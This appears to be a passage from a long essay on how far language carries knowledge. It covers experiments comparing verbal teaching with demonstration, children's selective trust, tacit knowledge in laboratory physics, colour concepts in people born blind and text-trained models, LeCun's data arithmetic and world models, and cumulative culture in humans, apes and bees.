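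*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language and demonstration more directly. In its first experiment, 208 pairs of people played an online game in which some coloured shapes earned a point and others lost one, and only the teacher knew which were which. After each round, teachers in one group sent the learner a chat message, while those in the other replayed the round as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of all eight kinds of shape, which were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow.

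When a single feature decided a shape's value, as when all blue shapes were good, language and demonstration both worked well. Language had a larger advantage when the rule was complicated, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Using a statistical model, Sumers and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times as high for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher pick up mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good.

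The researchers suspected that language did better because it can name the feature that matters, while a demonstration can only pick out particular objects. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 284 pairs, in which some teachers could see which objects were good but not their shape, colour or fill. Those who had to use language could only send messages like "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners did worse, and even with the simplest rules scored fewer points than learners who watched a demonstration.

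Demonstrations lost almost nothing, because a teacher who collects the good objects helps the learner whether or not the two see the same features. Three-quarters of the demonstrations earned the maximum score. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had already found in *Show or Tell?* that demonstration is more robust than explanation when teacher and learner perceive different things. Advice therefore saves the most when the lesson is an abstract rule and both sides have words for the features in it. This fits Park's decision to put learning by watching and learning through language on the same level, while treating language as more powerful.

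### What a teacher leaves out

Advice can also reduce what a learner discovers alone. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, explain this with another version of Bayes' rule. They assume that a helpful teacher chooses the demonstration that will make the learner most confident of the truth:

P(d | h) ∝ P(h | d)

Here d is the demonstration and h is the truth about, say, a toy. The left side is the teacher's probability of choosing d, and the right side is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d. A learner who expects teachers to choose demonstrations this way can draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out.

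Suppose a child thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a squeaking toy also has a hidden light. If an adult makes the toy squeak by accident, the child learns nothing about the light. But if a teacher who knows the toy shows only the squeak, the child should doubt that there is a light, because the teacher would probably have shown it too. If the teacher would leave out a real light 20% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

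Bonawitz and colleagues tested the idea on 85 preschoolers in a science museum. Each child was given a toy with a squeaker and three less obvious features: a light, a musical pad and a mirror. An experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways, then left the child to play.

| How the experimenter introduced the toy | Playing time (seconds) | Different actions tried | Other features found, out of 3 |
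|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the child about the squeaker | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeaker, then had to rush off | 180 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Set off the squeaker "by accident" | 133 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Showed the child the toy only | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children who had an uninterrupted lesson explored least and spent 68% of their time on the squeaker. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison, because those children saw the same demonstration but had reason to think the teacher hadn't finished. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson meant for another child, but not after one meant for an adult, perhaps because they assumed an adult would already know different things.

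*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) repeated the main comparison with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy. Children who had watched a lesson again tried fewer kinds of action, an average of 4.4 compared with about 6 in the other groups. They also found fewer of the toy's other features, but this difference was not significant after correction for testing two hypotheses. In a new condition, children had to find one feature themselves before the adult told them, "This is how this toy can be played with!" They tried 5.8 kinds of action, about as many as children who had no lesson, and still spent about half their time on the feature the adult had pointed out.

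The narrowing seems to depend on how an adult teaches. *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers* reports that children learned more when a teacher replaced some direct instruction with questions. Wording matters too. The review *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* reports that children copy pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

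### Whom to believe

The red square example assumed that the player already knew how reliable the speaker was. In practice, a listener has to work this out. Suppose the player thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful or careless, in the sense used earlier. A warning from this speaker raises the player's estimate of the chance that red kills from 0.2 to 0.5. If the player had already caught the speaker giving one false warning, the same warning would raise it only to 0.38.

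Children start making similar judgements early. In the classic test, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly. When both then offer new information, preschoolers mostly accept it from the person who was right before. Confidence also sways them, but less than accuracy. In an experiment from *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers agreed with the more confident of two speakers in 59% of trials when they knew nothing else about either speaker, but in only about 40% when they had already heard the confident one make mistakes.

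Advice has to be informative as well as correct to be useful. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* found that children would rather learn from a speaker who makes informative claims they cannot check than from one who only states truisms. The formula gives the same result, because a truism is equally likely whatever the world is like, so hearing it doesn't change the listener's beliefs.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to a speaker's intentions. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a stranger entered a kindergarten room, claimed to know a child's parents and invited the child out to a car for a present. Among the five- and six-year-olds, 11 of 30 agreed to go when the stranger gave the parents' correct names, but only 2 did when the names were wrong. About 60% of the three- and four-year-olds agreed in either case. The older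 children were better at noticing mistakes, but a stranger who knows a parent's name may still be dangerous. The people who wrote advice for the video games shared in their readers' success, so they had no reason to deceive them.

Warnings from parents and teachers seem to have protected the children better. When the stranger was a man, all 34 children who refused to go with him had learned from their parents and teachers about the danger of abduction, while 17 of the 23 who agreed had not. Age may explain part of this difference, since older children were more likely to refuse and had probably heard more warnings.

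## What descriptions fail to carry

Advice did little for players in the video games that depended on fast reactions, but Park's carrying claim covers such skills too. The claim is most likely to fail when an honest expert can't put what they know into words, or when the listener lacks the sense the words refer to.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

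In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge among physicists, who publish their methods. His case was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The hard part was passing electricity evenly through the gas without a spark. The laser was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built a simple one could build another in a few days. It was easy to tell whether an attempt had succeeded.

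In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one. Collins added in a later book that nobody had succeeded by learning from a middleman who had not built the laser himself.

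Visits often failed too, because the experts didn't know which details mattered. One of them had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One British group found them impossible to make. A second British group had filed them roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

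Some of the failures had nothing to do with the limits of language. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, and several scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. One claimed to have told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Telephone calls also helped, even though they carry only speech, so part of what the articles lacked was the chance to ask questions, which Turing also thought essential to teaching. Collins conceded that a laboratory might one day build the laser from published sources. An American group set out to follow a later, much more detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers, but first telephoned its writers to check the measurements.

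### Five reasons why instructions fall short

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge more broadly, as whatever scientists can pass on in person but can't or haven't put into words, formulae or diagrams. He divided it into five kinds, some of which cause more trouble for Park than others.

| Kind | Why the instructions fall short | Could a better description help? |
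|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it | Yes, if someone writes it down |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Yes, once the right question comes up |
| Ostensive | The learner has to see or feel something | Not by itself |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without noticing | Yes, once someone notices it |
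| Uncognized | The expert has no idea how they do it, as when people speak their native language | Disputed, since some of it may never be possible to explain |

Park's definition requires only that a suitable description exist, so a secret or an overlooked detail does not refute it. But a description that nobody can yet give is no use to a learner who needs help today.

Collins's example was a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long a crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside the university had measured more than about 50 million. Energy that leaks into the thread holding the crystal lowers the reading, so the result depends on how the experimenter hangs it.

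In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group worked for three more weeks on a crystal he had left behind, trying 20 ways of hanging it, before he discovered that it was worse than he had told them. They kept trying because a week of working with him had convinced them that he was honest and skilled. He returned in 1999, and they spent 90 hours together in the laboratory and got a reading above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

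The visits conveyed trust as well as technique, and trust mattered because a sceptic would have given up. Collins also noted that scientists often manage to put a skill into words as they come to understand it, or build it into equipment that anyone can use. The gaps in today's instructions are therefore a poor guide to what instructions can never convey. The twin who learned to ride a bicycle is a stronger counterexample than the laser, because the laws of cycling are well known and reading them still doesn't teach anyone to balance.

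### Knowing colour without seeing it

People born blind have heard about colours all their lives without seeing any, so studying them can show how far words can replace a sense. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people about the appearance of animals, for instance by having them order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour.

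Blind and sighted people largely agreed on everything except colour. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows.

The result for colour was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead work out most of an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Someone who hears that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

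Two groups replied in the same journal. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that a listener could learn how animals look from the way people use words across many texts, without hearing a direct description. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis found that sighted people's language gives little information about the typical colours of animals. The two replies are compatible. Speakers seldom mention what everyone present can see, so a crow's colour may come up less often than its habits.

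A later study by Bedny's group, Kim and colleagues (2021), found that language conveys the principles of colour better than it conveys individual facts. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects.

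Some differences between blind and sighted people remain even where blind people know the facts. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, participants expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people made relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that nobody can pick up. The two groups did not differ for objects that people handle. For "banana", for example, both might start by miming peeling one.

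A gap between blind and sighted people doesn't always mean that blind people know less. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups disagree more about which birds or mammals are similar than about which places are. It also points out that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on looks when they compare animals, while experts, and people who live closer to nature, rely more on behaviour and ecology. Sight may therefore encourage people to judge birds by their appearance.

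### Perception in models trained on text

A language model trained only on text is a more extreme case than a blind person, who can still learn about the world through touch and hearing. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar two sensations are, based on text such as the code of a colour or the frequency of a tone, and compared the ratings with people's. The six sets of sensations covered pitch, loudness, colours, consonants, tastes and timbre.

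The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six sets, and their answers could be used to reconstruct the colour wheel, in which red shades through purple into blue. Training on images as well as text gave GPT-4 no particular advantage on colour. The colour wheel result would support the carrying claim even if the models had read about the wheel in textbooks, because the claim is about what a learner can get from words.

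Xu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap by asking about a wider range of features. They had language models rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on features such as how pleasant the thing named is, how strongly people experience it through smell, and how much they use their hands with it. The models' ratings resembled people's most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and hardly at all on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

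The two studies addressed different questions, and what a text-trained model recovers depends on what people have written down. People have measured and written about whether orange is closer to red than to green, but few have written about how much they use their feet when thinking about a ladder.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Randall Balestriero of Brown University and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared text models with image models. LeCun is the best-known critic of the view that text is enough for human-level intelligence, so their evidence for how much text contains is especially interesting. They used 1,024 texts, each with a matching image. For each pair, they listed the ten texts most similar to its text according to a text model, and the ten images most similar to its image according to an image model.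 They then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists.

By chance, 1% of the items would match. The best language model tested, with 72 billion weights, reached 15.4%. A much smaller text network, with 109 million weights, reached 18.4% after learning to treat different texts about the same image as similar. This gave it some indirect help from vision, because the researchers had grouped the texts by image, and an image-captioning model had written two of the three texts for each image.

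A month later, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, removed most of that help by training a network of the same size on Wikipedia alone. They had a language model rewrite each passage after telling it to imagine the scene behind the text. The network matched the image model better than language models with up to 284 billion weights did, although the researchers still used a few hundred matching pairs to choose the best instructions. Text evidently contains more about how the world looks than ordinary language models extract from it.

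*Platonic Reasoning* also proves a limit. Suppose an image model g turns an image y into a list of k numbers, and x is a text about that image. The best estimate of those numbers that anyone can make from the text is their average over all the images the text could describe:

b(x) = E[g(y) | x]

Let ρ be the average correlation between the text's best estimates and the true numbers, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a text model also produces k numbers, and both lists use the same standard scale. However well anyone lines the lists up, the average squared distance between them is at least

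2k(1 − ρ)

In a simple example, each image shows a cube or a sphere, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. The image model records the shape as 1 or −1 and the colour as 1 or −1, so k = 2. If the texts always name the shape and never the colour, the correlations are 1 for shape and 0 for colour, ρ is 0.5, and the distance is at least 2. If half the texts also mention the colour, the correlation for colour rises to √0.5, or about 0.71. Then ρ is about 0.85 and the minimum distance falls to about 0.59. The minimum reaches zero only when every text mentions the colour.

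No training method or extra data can recover what the texts don't reveal. But the theorem concerns the texts people happen to write, so language might still be able to express the missing information. A learner also may not need it. If nothing the learner does depends on whether the cube is red, its policy can be perfect without that fact.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun argues that text leaves out too much of what matters. Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: Training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence", 30 November 2026) reports his calculation. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, the word-like pieces into which a model divides text, at about three bytes each. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. By comparison, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about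 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves.

| Source | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Typical language model | 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 terabytes |
| Upper estimate of public text | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 90 terabytes |
| A four-year-old's vision | 57.6 million seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 terabytes |

LeCun rounds both sides to about 100 terabytes, which is fair for an estimate this rough. Before rounding, the child has 1.3 to 1.9 times as much data. The several thousand years that Sina reports a person would need to read all this text is far too low. If each token is a word, as LeCun assumes, someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 150,000 years to read 20 trillion.

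Even if LeCun's arithmetic is correct, his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. If only the number of bytes mattered, a language model would know about as much as a four-year-old, but language models know biochemistry and four-year-olds don't. LeCun also needs the premise that vision provides something text lacks, such as an intuitive grasp of how objects move and what causes what. The arithmetic does show that the internet holds less data than it seems to, since a small child takes in as much through vision alone.

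One reply is that raw data differs from usable information. If the bitten postman spent half a minute walking up the path, his eyes sent his brain about 60 megabytes, while the sentence "The dog behind the green gate bites" takes 35 bytes. The sentence leaves out nearly everything he saw but keeps the part that the next postman needs. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human perception and action handle only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a child would process about 72 megabytes in 16,000 waking hours, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

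Zheng and Meister measured how much information people use to act, but LeCun can reasonably answer that the brain may learn from far more than that. Most of what a child sees is predictable from what they saw a moment earlier, so the child can learn by making predictions and checking them against what comes next. The postman's colleague could also leave out most of the scene only because his listener already knew what gates and dogs are like. A listener who didn't would need a much longer description, or would need to see them.

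Another reply is that people born blind receive none of LeCun's 115 terabytes and still develop full human intelligence. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their conceptual knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for things people usually learn about by sight. This shows that human intelligence can develop without vision, but not that it can develop without first-hand experience, because blind children still touch, hear and move through the world, and nobody has grown up with language but no senses.

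In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue that text is worth more than its size suggests because many minds have already processed it. Few people, if any, could invent number words alone, but children readily learn them along with the rest of the language. A byte of text may therefore contain what many people have observed and thought, while a byte from the optic nerve contains a fragment of one person's view. Lupyan and colleagues expect AI trained only on non-linguistic data to do well at the kinds of intelligence other animals have, but to struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

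LeCun and Park disagree less than they seem to. LeCun argues against the idea that learning from language is enough for human-level AI, a claim Park doesn't make, and both want machines to have their own experience. They differ mainly over what sets human intelligence apart. Park thinks it is learning from other people through language, while LeCun expects most of what matters to come from learning about the world.

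### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build AI based on this argument. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun, at a conference in Paris in July, called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. On its website, AMI Labs states its belief that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world."

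AMI is developing world models that learn from cameras and other sensors, using a design LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model can predict the next word, but a video model can't predict every pixel, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable. A JEPA instead predicts a simplified representation. Given video of a street, for example, it might predict that the car ahead will stop without predicting how each leaf on a tree will move. If the model also accounts for a machine's possible actions, the machine could use it to compare plans before moving. AMI's intended uses include robotics, industrial control and healthcare, and VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* reports a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla.

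AMI's public results so far are research papers, including the two on text and images. *Platonic Reasoning* also tested whether a model of the physical world could be useful with little accompanying text. The researchers connected a network trained on physical simulations, such as fluids in motion, to a language model, using only ten matching pairs of simulation and description. For each new simulation, the system looked up the five most relevant descriptions in a collection of text and gave them to the language model, which answered questions about the simulation.

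This system scored 66.2 on open questions, while a leading model that handles images and text scored 51.3 after extra training on the same ten pairs. With five random descriptions, the system's score fell to 36.4, so it was using what it had learned from the simulations. Ordinary models still did better on photographs and sounds, which they have trained on heavily. The experiment supports LeCun's view that a network can learn about the world without language. But the system needed human writing to explain what it had detected, which fits Lupyan and colleagues' view as well.

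### Robots

Robots are a good test of what descriptions fail to carry because they have to turn what they know into movement. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained RT-2 on images and text from the web and on recorded robot demonstrations. In situations that the demonstrations had not covered, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. The web data gave RT-2 general knowledge that it could use to choose what to pick up, even among objects that no robot had handled. However, its developers noted that the web data had not taught it any new movements, so it learned how to pick things up only from the robot demonstrations.

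Robot control has improved since then, partly through practice inside world models. In October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presented a JEPA that learns to predict the effects of actions and to choose actions at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it planned about 32 times faster and raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact. On tasks with many steps, it raised the rate from 10.9% to 46.2%, still less than half. It was competitive with established methods at copying demonstrated behaviour in simulation and on physical robots.

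Robots' difficulty with movement fits the results of Xu and colleagues, who found that language models differed most from people on features involving the body. But this difficulty is weak evidence that words can't carry such skills, because robots have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models have text, and their hands are cruder than ours. Animals also start with instincts, which Park placed at Level 1. A foal can stand within hours of birth, without words or practice.

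Robots can share skills in a way that people can't. Once one robot has learned to hang a crystal from a thread, engineers can copy its weights into another of the same model. The Glasgow group needed two summers and a visitor from Moscow to learn the same skill. Copying weights passes on tacit knowledge without putting it into words, so a machine may be able to use another machine's experience in a way that Park's conjecture about language doesn't cover.

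## Knowledge that accumulates over generations, in people and in machines

People can't copy skills directly from one brain to another, as engineers can between robots, so every generation has to learn everything afresh. People still know far more than their ancestors did because of *cumulative culture*, knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one person could have invented it. The cognitive science encyclopedia OECS gives the smartphone as an example.

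The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the way knowledge accumulates over generations to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forwards but can't slip back. Someone improves a tool, others learn the better version before everyone forgets it, and the next improvement builds on it.

Park's claim about humans is true if people owe most of their abilities to this process and the process needs language. But many animals also learn from one another, so the evidence has to show what language adds.

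### Skills that nobody worked out alone

In the last 60,000 years humans have spread over a wider range than any other land species. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people could not have adapted to so many places without learning from others, and that intelligence, which many people credit for this spread, is not enough.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how the Central Inuit of northern Canada hunted seals in winter at the holes in the sea ice where seals come up to breathe. A hunter had to find a hole, check by smell that a seal still used it, feel the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler, and then wait without moving. He needed a harpoon whose head came off inside the seal but stayed tied to a line. There was no wood to burn, so his family cooked over a soapstone lamp that burned seal fat. According to *The cultural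 evolution of technology*, a manual of Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages.

Sir John Franklin's British expedition tried to survive in the same region without this knowledge. Its two ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and all the men died, although Inuit had long lived in the area. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island with a crew of six. He spent two winters there, learned from the local Inuit how to dress in skins and drive dogs, and sailed on.

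The two expeditions are weak evidence on their own. Stranded explorers might survive without hunting as the Inuit did, if they found another way to kill enough seals. Franklin's men were also ill, and there were probably too many of them for the land to feed.

In Henrich's example of cassava, a person who trusts tradition does better than one who experiments. Bitter varieties of this root release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave part of the result to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough cyanide would remain to cause harm over several years. Someone who learned only from their own rewards would drop the extra steps, because doing so saves work immediately and the illness appears much later.

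This example fits Park's conjecture only in part. The cook benefits from other people's experience, but nobody has to describe that experience to her, and perhaps nobody ever understood it. She could learn the policy by watching her mother, but she doesn't receive the observations and rewards that would justify it.

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) reproduced something similar in a laboratory. People in chains of five adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person saw the previous player's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the players' understanding of why did not improve. In another version, players could also write a theory for the next person. These theories usually covered only one of the two factors that mattered, and people who inherited one tended to explore only that factor, much as the preschoolers who learned about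 the squeaker tried a narrower range of things.

### How a group gains or loses a skill

Henrich published a simple model of the ratchet in 2004. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or insight. The average skill of the group then changes by

Δ = β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the best person, β is how much the learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. A larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. When Δ is positive, the skill improves from one generation to the next, and when it is negative, the group loses the skill.

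Suppose β is 1. If a typical learner's shortfall, α, is 7, the skill improves only in groups of more than about 600 people. If better teaching reduces α to 5, about 80 people are enough. The role of language in this model is therefore to reduce α.

Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania lost several complex tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) disputed this explanation, arguing that the archaeological record doesn't show a reliable link between population size and complex technology. The model also assumes that everyone can recognise and reach the best person to copy. The model's account of copying losses doesn't depend on the Tasmanian case, though, and researchers have tested it directly.

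### Stone tools passed from hand to hand

About 2.5 million years ago, early humans began striking one stone with another to knock off sharp flakes. This technique, which archaeologists call Oldowan, changed little for some 700,000 years. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) tested how well modern people could pass it on with and without speech.

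The 184 participants, students at the University of St Andrews, formed chains. Each had five minutes to learn from a tutor, then made as many good flakes as possible from a one-kilogram piece of flint, and then tutored the next person. One of two trained experimenters taught the first person in each chain. There were five conditions with six chains each, and each condition after the first allowed everything the previous one did.

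| What the pupil could learn from | Usable flakes made | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 16 | 3% |
| Watching the tutor as well | 18 | 4% |
| A tutor who could also slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 20 | 6% |
| Gestures as well | 22 | 7% |
| Speech as well | 25 | 10% |

These are estimates for the first pupil in a chain. Watching was hardly better than studying the finished flakes, probably because the blow is too quick for onlookers to see what matters. Speech helped most, and let tutors name the "platform angle", the angle of the stone's edge at the point to hit. A pupil who has a name for something can look for it and teach it to others. Sumers and colleagues found the same advantage of language in their game with coloured shapes.

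Speech was added to a live demonstration, so the result shows that language improves teaching by example, not that it can replace it. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) tested speech without gesture. Participants taught this way did worse than those who learned from gesture alone or from gesture and speech together, and were less satisfied with the teaching. For a skill like this one, words taught less well than gesture, which counts against the claim that language carries knowledge from one person to another.

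No chain in the stone-tool experiment improved on its teacher. Even with speech, performance fell from person to person, and by the fifth person it was about equal across conditions. Tutors further along the chain said less, and more of what they said was wrong. Advice about the platform angle soon disappeared, while advice about striking near the edge lasted longer. We would expect a decline from Henrich's formula. With one pupil in each generation, N is 1 and ln N is zero, so the skill falls whenever α is more than 0.58β, and α is large after only five minutes of teaching. Morgan and colleagues expect that practice between lessons would have preserved the skill for longer, and concede that the conditions might have converged with more time.

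Simpler tasks may not need language. In experiments by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, chains of adults made paper planes that flew further from one person to the next, even when a participant could only inspect earlier planes. People can see from a paper plane how it was folded, but they can't see from a flake how its maker held the hammer. OECS reports that people can improve simple tools by copying the product alone, if its design shows how to make it. Language therefore seems to matter more as skills become harder to infer from watching.

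### Children, chimpanzees and capuchins

Tomasello's research team gave mental tests to 105 young children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the children did better than the apes only at social learning. The natural next step was to test whether this ability lets children build on one another's discoveries.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, made a puzzle box that opened in three stages:

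1. Push a door aside to get a small reward.
2. Press a button so that the door slides further, to get a better one.
3. Turn a dial so that the door slides further still, to get the best.

The researchers gave the box to eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, 35 children in all, and to groups of chimpanzees and one group of capuchin monkeys. The chimpanzees and monkeys could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win increasingly large stickers.

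| | Time with the box | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.5 hours per group | 15 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees without a trained demonstrator | 30 hours per group | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchins | 53 hours | None |

In four more chimpanzee groups, the researchers trained one female to open all three stages, but this didn't help the others much. The chimpanzees evidently wanted the better food, since some tried to fish it out through the smelling holes with stalks.

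The children helped one another in ways that the animals did not. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases of teaching, all verbal, such as "push that button there", and 215 occasions when a child gave away a sticker. The children also copied each other's actions more than the animals did. Children who received more instruction got further, and the 11 who received no help of any kind all failed to reach stage 3. But 6 of the 15 children who reached stage 3 had received no verbal teaching, so it helped but was not necessary.

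The experiment did not test children working alone, but Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. They gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine opened all three stages, compared with 15 children in groups, but a difference of this size could be due to chance. Children in groups had an advantage mainly in getting started, as 27 of them reached at least stage 1, compared with 16 of those working alone. Being in a group may have made children bolder without teaching them much.

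Reindl and colleagues conclude that whether the puzzle box shows cumulative culture depends on how the term is defined. Some researchers require only that a behaviour improves as learners pass it on, and the puzzle box meets that standard. Others also require a result that no individual could reach alone, which the puzzle box doesn't show. The second definition matters more for Park, because a child who could have found the solution alone didn't depend on other people for it.

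### Games with two lives

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 adults in ten chains of eight and let them pass on only text. Everyone played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each, then edited the message they had received and passed it to the next player. Their bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

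The first players completed almost 20 levels in all. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before and used fewer key presses to win a level. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, after about the same number of lives. The messages thus preserved nearly everything that a single player would have remembered. Colas and colleagues later ran a similar chain with copies of their program.

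The chains preserved knowledge better than the toolmakers did partly because a message stayed on the page. Players received the old text in an editing box. About 80% of their changes were additions, and the median length grew from two sentences to six. When one player did badly, the message usually survived, so the next player could recover. Successful players made the most changes, including deletions.

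Most of the sentences described how the game worked or what to do, and both kinds helped the next player. As in Colas and colleagues' experiment, people mainly passed on rules. The researchers grouped sentences about a player's own particular experiences with admissions of ignorance and found no clear benefit from the combined category. Because the category is mixed, the experiment is a poor test of Park's idea about reports of experience.

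All the chains used language, so the experiment can't show that language was necessary. The researchers suggest letting players pass on recordings of their games instead. No chain clearly learned more than one person could with enough lives. The experiment shows that text can preserve accumulated knowledge over eight generations, on problems that one person can solve.

### Bees and chimpanzees that learn what they could not invent

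Two studies published in March 2024 challenge the view, held by many researchers until recently, that only people can learn from others what they could not discover for themselves.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box of sugar water that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way, which gave no reward, and then pushing a red one. In three colonies without a teacher, no bee opened a box in 36 or 72 hours. The experimenters could train bees to do it only after putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. But when 15 untrained bees foraged alongside trained ones, five learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

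All five bees that learned had followed teachers that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. A bee following close behind makes the same movement and then finds sugar. Learning this way may be simpler than imitation, and it would explain why no bee learned from the teachers that pushed the tabs separately.

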